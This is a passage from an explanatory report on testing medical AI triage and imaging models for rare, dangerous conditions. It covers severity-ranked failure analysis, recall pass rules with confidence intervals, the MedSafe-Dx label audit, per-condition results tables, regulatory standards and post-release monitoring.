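The missed collapsed lung scores no higher than a harmless false alarm. Liu and colleagues warn against treating this score as a measure of safety or using it to set a cut-off for acceptable risk. For triage, it is better to sort failures by severity and then by time to harm, and to use frequency only to plan case collection. Time to harm matters because it determines whether someone else can catch the mistake first. A radiologist who reads the X-ray the next morning will probably still find the nodule in time, but the patient with the collapsed lung may have died by then.

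A team's list can have gaps, and two teams may produce different lists. Gilmore and Rowbottom applied the method to lung radiotherapy in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* and recommend regularly comparing the list with local incident reports.

Published research can fill other gaps. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a text-only test of triage advice, puts a condition in its top danger tier if any of three sources supports it: the severity rating in its dataset, Newman-Toker's list of the diseases that do the most harm when doctors miss them, or at least two of three other studies of missed diagnoses. A source can raise a condition's tier but never lower it.

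### Setting the pass rules

A simple pass rule requires the lower limit of the 95% interval for recall to be at least 80%. Clinicians may want 90% or more for conditions that kill within hours. The rule also needs a minimum specificity, or a model could pass by flagging everybody.

The pass rule determines how many cases a category needs before it counts as tested. If a model finds all n cases, the lower Wilson limit is n ÷ (n + 3.84), which reaches 80% at 16 cases and 90% at 35. If a category has too few cases for even a perfect score to pass, the report should mark it "not tested". A few cases can still be enough to fail a model, since a model that finds none of four cases has an upper Wilson limit of 49%.

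Specifying the analysis in advance also guards against chance findings. In two small rounds of MedSafe-Dx, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly better when the question mentioned that the doctor suspected something harmless. Before drawing 900 new cases, Cortico specified a single test with a correction for comparing seven models, and the benefit disappeared in the new cases.

### Checking the labels

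Wrong labels can make a good model fail an evaluation or a dangerous one pass. MedSafe-Dx is a well-documented example. The test gives a model the intake summary of a synthetic patient and scores whether the model flags a dangerous condition. Its original labels came from a public dataset that assigns each disease a single severity rating.

Clinicians who reviewed the models' answers noticed that many of those marked wrong looked reasonable. Cortico Health Technologies then audited 150 cases against a new reference based on medical literature. The reference gave a clear answer in 142 cases, and the old labels disagreed with it in 37 of them. In 25 of those 37, the labels were wrong because they gave every case of a disease the same rating. For example, one patient with anaemia was taking a blood thinner and had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, but the case was labelled "benign"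 because uncomplicated anaemia is benign.

These labels distorted the safety scores in both directions. The old scoring counted a combined 156 dangerous misses for seven models, but only 89 of those answers (57%) were unsafe according to the reference. Of the 325 answers that were unsafe according to the reference, the old scoring had passed or ignored 140 (43%). The strongest models lost most of their points on answers that were probably safe. For example, only one of GPT-5.6 Terra's nine supposed misses was unsafe according to the reference.

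GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked first and second on an early version of the leaderboard. On the revised test, they rank 9th and 19th of 20. Their ranks fell partly because of newer models, but that doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 now misses 2% of serious cases and Maverick misses 17%.

Cortico also set pass criteria for the new labels. On 250 fresh cases, the labels failed three criteria, mostly because of one group of patients with mild conditions. The company removed that group and drew another 250 cases. The labels then met five of six criteria, and the company dropped the one labelling rule that had failed. But removing doubtful cases made the test easier. In the audit, 27.0% of the models' answers were unsafe according to the reference on the cases that the new rules exclude, compared with 14.8% on the cases they keep.

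There are good reasons to be cautious about the new reference too. Cortico sells clinical software, and AI models wrote the reference. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which rank second and fourth on the leaderboard, reviewed the cases. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks first, helped draft the labelling rules. Cortico discloses all this and has asked doctors to check the ratings, but they have not finished. The exact figures could change, but the doctors' original complaints make it unlikely that the old labels were right.

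### A results table with a row for each condition

MedSafe-Dx's results by condition show that a low overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate for one condition, even in some of the strongest current models. GPT-6 Astra missed 14 of 640 serious cases (2.2%), but 11 of those misses were among the test's 25 pancreatic cancers. Its recall for pancreatic cancer was therefore 56%, with an interval of 37% to 73%, so it clearly fails an 80% rule even on 25 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 12 serious cases, none of them pancreatic cancer. All 12 were sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) or cluster headache, and the test had only eight serious cases of each.

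The result for pancreatic cancer may be partly an artefact, because the software that turned the data into text described jaundice, an important sign of this cancer, as a "yellow skin lesion". Readers can question the result on these grounds only because Cortico published the misses by condition.

The next table is a template for such a report, using an invented system that reads chest X-rays and advises patients how soon to seek care. A case counts as found if the advice is at least as urgent as the patient needs, and the lower limit for recall must reach 80%.

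| Category | Severity, time to harm | Cases | Recall (95% interval) | Specificity | Missed cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no drain | Critical, hours | 60 | 85% (74–92%) | 96% | 6 finding not mentioned, 3 urgency too low | Fails |
| Pneumonia | Critical, days | 200 | 92% (87–95%) | 91% | 10 finding not mentioned, 6 urgency too low | Passes |
| Fluid around the lung | Serious, days | 120 | 93% (87–97%) | 94% | 7 finding not mentioned, 1 urgency too low | Passes |
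| Air leaking from the bowel | Critical, hours | 4 | 4 of 4 (51–100%) | 99% | None | Not tested |
| Torn aorta | Critical, hours | 0 | No cases | 99% | No cases | Not tested |

Overall recall is 91%, which would easily pass. For collapsed lungs, the system found 51 of 60 cases, and the lower limit of 74% is below the rule's 80% minimum. The hospital therefore lacks the evidence it decided to require, though true recall could still be 80% or higher, since the interval extends to 92%. At an observed recall of 85%, the hospital would need 246 cases for the lower limit to reach 80%.

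The system had to find 55 of the 60 cases. Finding 54 would have given a lower limit of 79.85%, which rounds to 80%, so the rule should state beforehand whether rounding counts. This matters here because changing the system's instructions might correct the urgency it assigned to three collapsed lungs. Correcting all three would bring the total only to 54. The other six misses were errors in reading the image, which new instructions are less likely to fix.

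Reading the errors can also reveal a category to add to the results table. In the hip-fracture audit, unusually many errors involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditors then labelled every such hip in the data and found that the software was wrong on half of them, compared with 2.5% of all cases. A category found this way or through slice discovery needs testing on new cases.

### Responding to a category that fails

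Liu and colleagues describe several responses. A developer can retrain the model, change its alarm threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can have a person check the model's answers, avoid using the model for some patients, or stop using it altogether.

Suppose the hospital in the example takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 40 show an untreated collapsed lung. It could lower the threshold, which would raise recall to 95% but reduce specificity to 88%. Or it could have a doctor immediately read the X-rays of everyone with sudden chest pain or a recent injury. In the table, we assume that this group makes up 10% of patients and has 70% of the collapsed lungs, and that the doctor finds every collapsed lung in the group.

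| Option | Collapsed lungs missed | False alarms | X-rays a doctor reads at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 798 | 0 |
| Lower threshold | 2 | 2,395 | 0 |
| Doctor reads high-risk patients' X-rays | About 2 | 720 | 2,000 |

The lower threshold adds about 400 false alarms for each extra patient found. MedSafe-Dx counts a miss as seven times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, and by that standard the harm from the added false alarms would far outweigh the benefit. But Cortico based the ratio on the error rates that triage services tolerate (about 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage), not on measured harm. If a radiologist needs two minutes to dismiss a false alarm, 400 take about 13 hours, which many hospitals would accept to find one more patient who might otherwise die. The greater danger is that staff who get six or seven false alarms a day instead of two will start to ignore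 them.

A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. The hip-fracture software's recall fell at the threshold its developers had set in advance, according to the editorial *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022). Some models separate sick from healthy patients so poorly that no threshold helps much, as HuatuoGPT-Vision does for collapsed lungs. A chatbot that only writes text has no threshold to adjust, and telling it to be more cautious may increase false alarms in every category.

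Excluding a category works only if somebody can recognise it before the model runs. Staff can keep children's X-rays away from a model because they know each patient's age. They can't do this for collapsed lungs when the model's job is to find them, so an instruction such as "not for use in patients with a collapsed lung" would protect almost nobody.

The doctor in the table avoids this problem by selecting patients by symptoms, which staff know beforehand, but detecting the 12 collapsed lungs among the other patients still depends on the model. Liu and colleagues add that exclusion can create a two-tier service if the excluded patients get worse care, though in this example they would get faster care.

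Human checks fail for a similar reason if the reviewer sees only flagged cases. A radiologist who reviews 832 alarms can dismiss the false ones but will not see the six missed patients.

Retraining is the only response that improves the model itself. In Gurram's experiment, one round of training removed the model's ability to detect collapsed lungs, and later training on extra cases restored some of it. Because training can remove abilities, the developer has to retest every category, not only the one that failed.

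### What reporting standards and regulators require

Reporting standards cover most columns of the results table but don't require a row for each condition. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents STARD-AI, the standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* lists the items to report, including confidence intervals, the planned sample size, the range of disease severity, and any analysis of how accuracy varies. Error analysis and checks for bias need reporting only "if undertaken". A study could therefore comply while reporting a single recall figure for all emergencies. One team left the entries for sample size and error analysis blank in its completed checklist.

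*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist that includes results on measures chosen in advance, the number of patients and outcomes in each analysis, and performance after an update. The checklist also includes a discussion of fairness, but no item requires scores by subgroup or condition.

In the US, a rare condition is most likely to get its own performance result when a company lists it among the conditions its device detects, as Aidoc does. Multimodal models that answer any question have no such list. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

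The FDA's general guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a non-binding draft, so it can't require a company to publish its model's recall for every dangerous condition. The FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority part of its guidance agenda.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to test them before release and monitor them afterwards. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so binding rules on rare conditions are unlikely soon.

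The EU's AI Act is more explicit about subgroups. For high-risk systems, the instructions must state performance for "specific persons or groups of persons" where appropriate. Because this refers to groups of people rather than medical conditions, a company could report recall by age and sex without showing that its model misses a torn aorta. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. For now, device makers follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence for a device's stated purpose.

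### Checking the model after release

Hospitals can't leave monitoring to regulators yet. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the US has more than 1,600 authorised AI devices and no central system for tracking how well they work in use, though the FDA has just commissioned one. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists the options the agency is considering: repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for gradual changes in performance.

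The best way to find the software's misses depends on who else reads the scans. If a radiologist reads every scan, the hospital can search the final reports for each critical condition and list the scans that the software did not flag. This takes little work and covers all patients, but it can't find cases that the radiologist also missed. If nobody routinely reads the unflagged scans, someone has to check a sample of them.

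In the example with six missed collapsed lungs a year, a random 5% of the unflagged X-rays (about 960) would include a miss only about once every three years. If all 960 came from patients with sudden chest pain or a recent injury, they would include about two misses a year. That sample would never include a miss in the other patients, so a hospital should also keep a smaller random sample and reweight the two to estimate the overall miss rate.

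Staff will learn of other misses from complaints, return visits and deaths. Clinicians should review each miss, record its type, and check whether the model also missed similar patients. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting misses even when another safeguard prevented harm, because other hospitals may not have that safeguard.

They also suggest agreeing on a minimum performance level in advance and withdrawing the device immediately if it falls below that level. For a rare condition, the limit has to work with few cases. Suppose a hospital stops using the model for collapsed lungs if it misses three or more in any block of 20 cases. A model with a true recall of 95% would fail a block 7.5% of the time, and one whose recall had dropped to 70% would fail 96% of the time. At 40 cases a year, each block takes six months to fill, so even a severe drop could go unnoticed for months.

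Software updates can cause such a drop suddenly. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can agree on certain changes with the agency beforehand. It can then release them without a new application each time, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A product built on another company's model can also change when that company updates the model. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model too.

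After each update, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and compare the results patient by patient. Both versions might find 51 of the 60 collapsed lungs, but the new one could find five that the old one missed and miss five that the old one found. If the five newly missed cases are all small collapses, the update may have made the model worse at detecting small collapses even though overall recall stayed at 85%. The hospital should keep these cases private so that no developer trains on them, and replace them once it has used them to choose a threshold.
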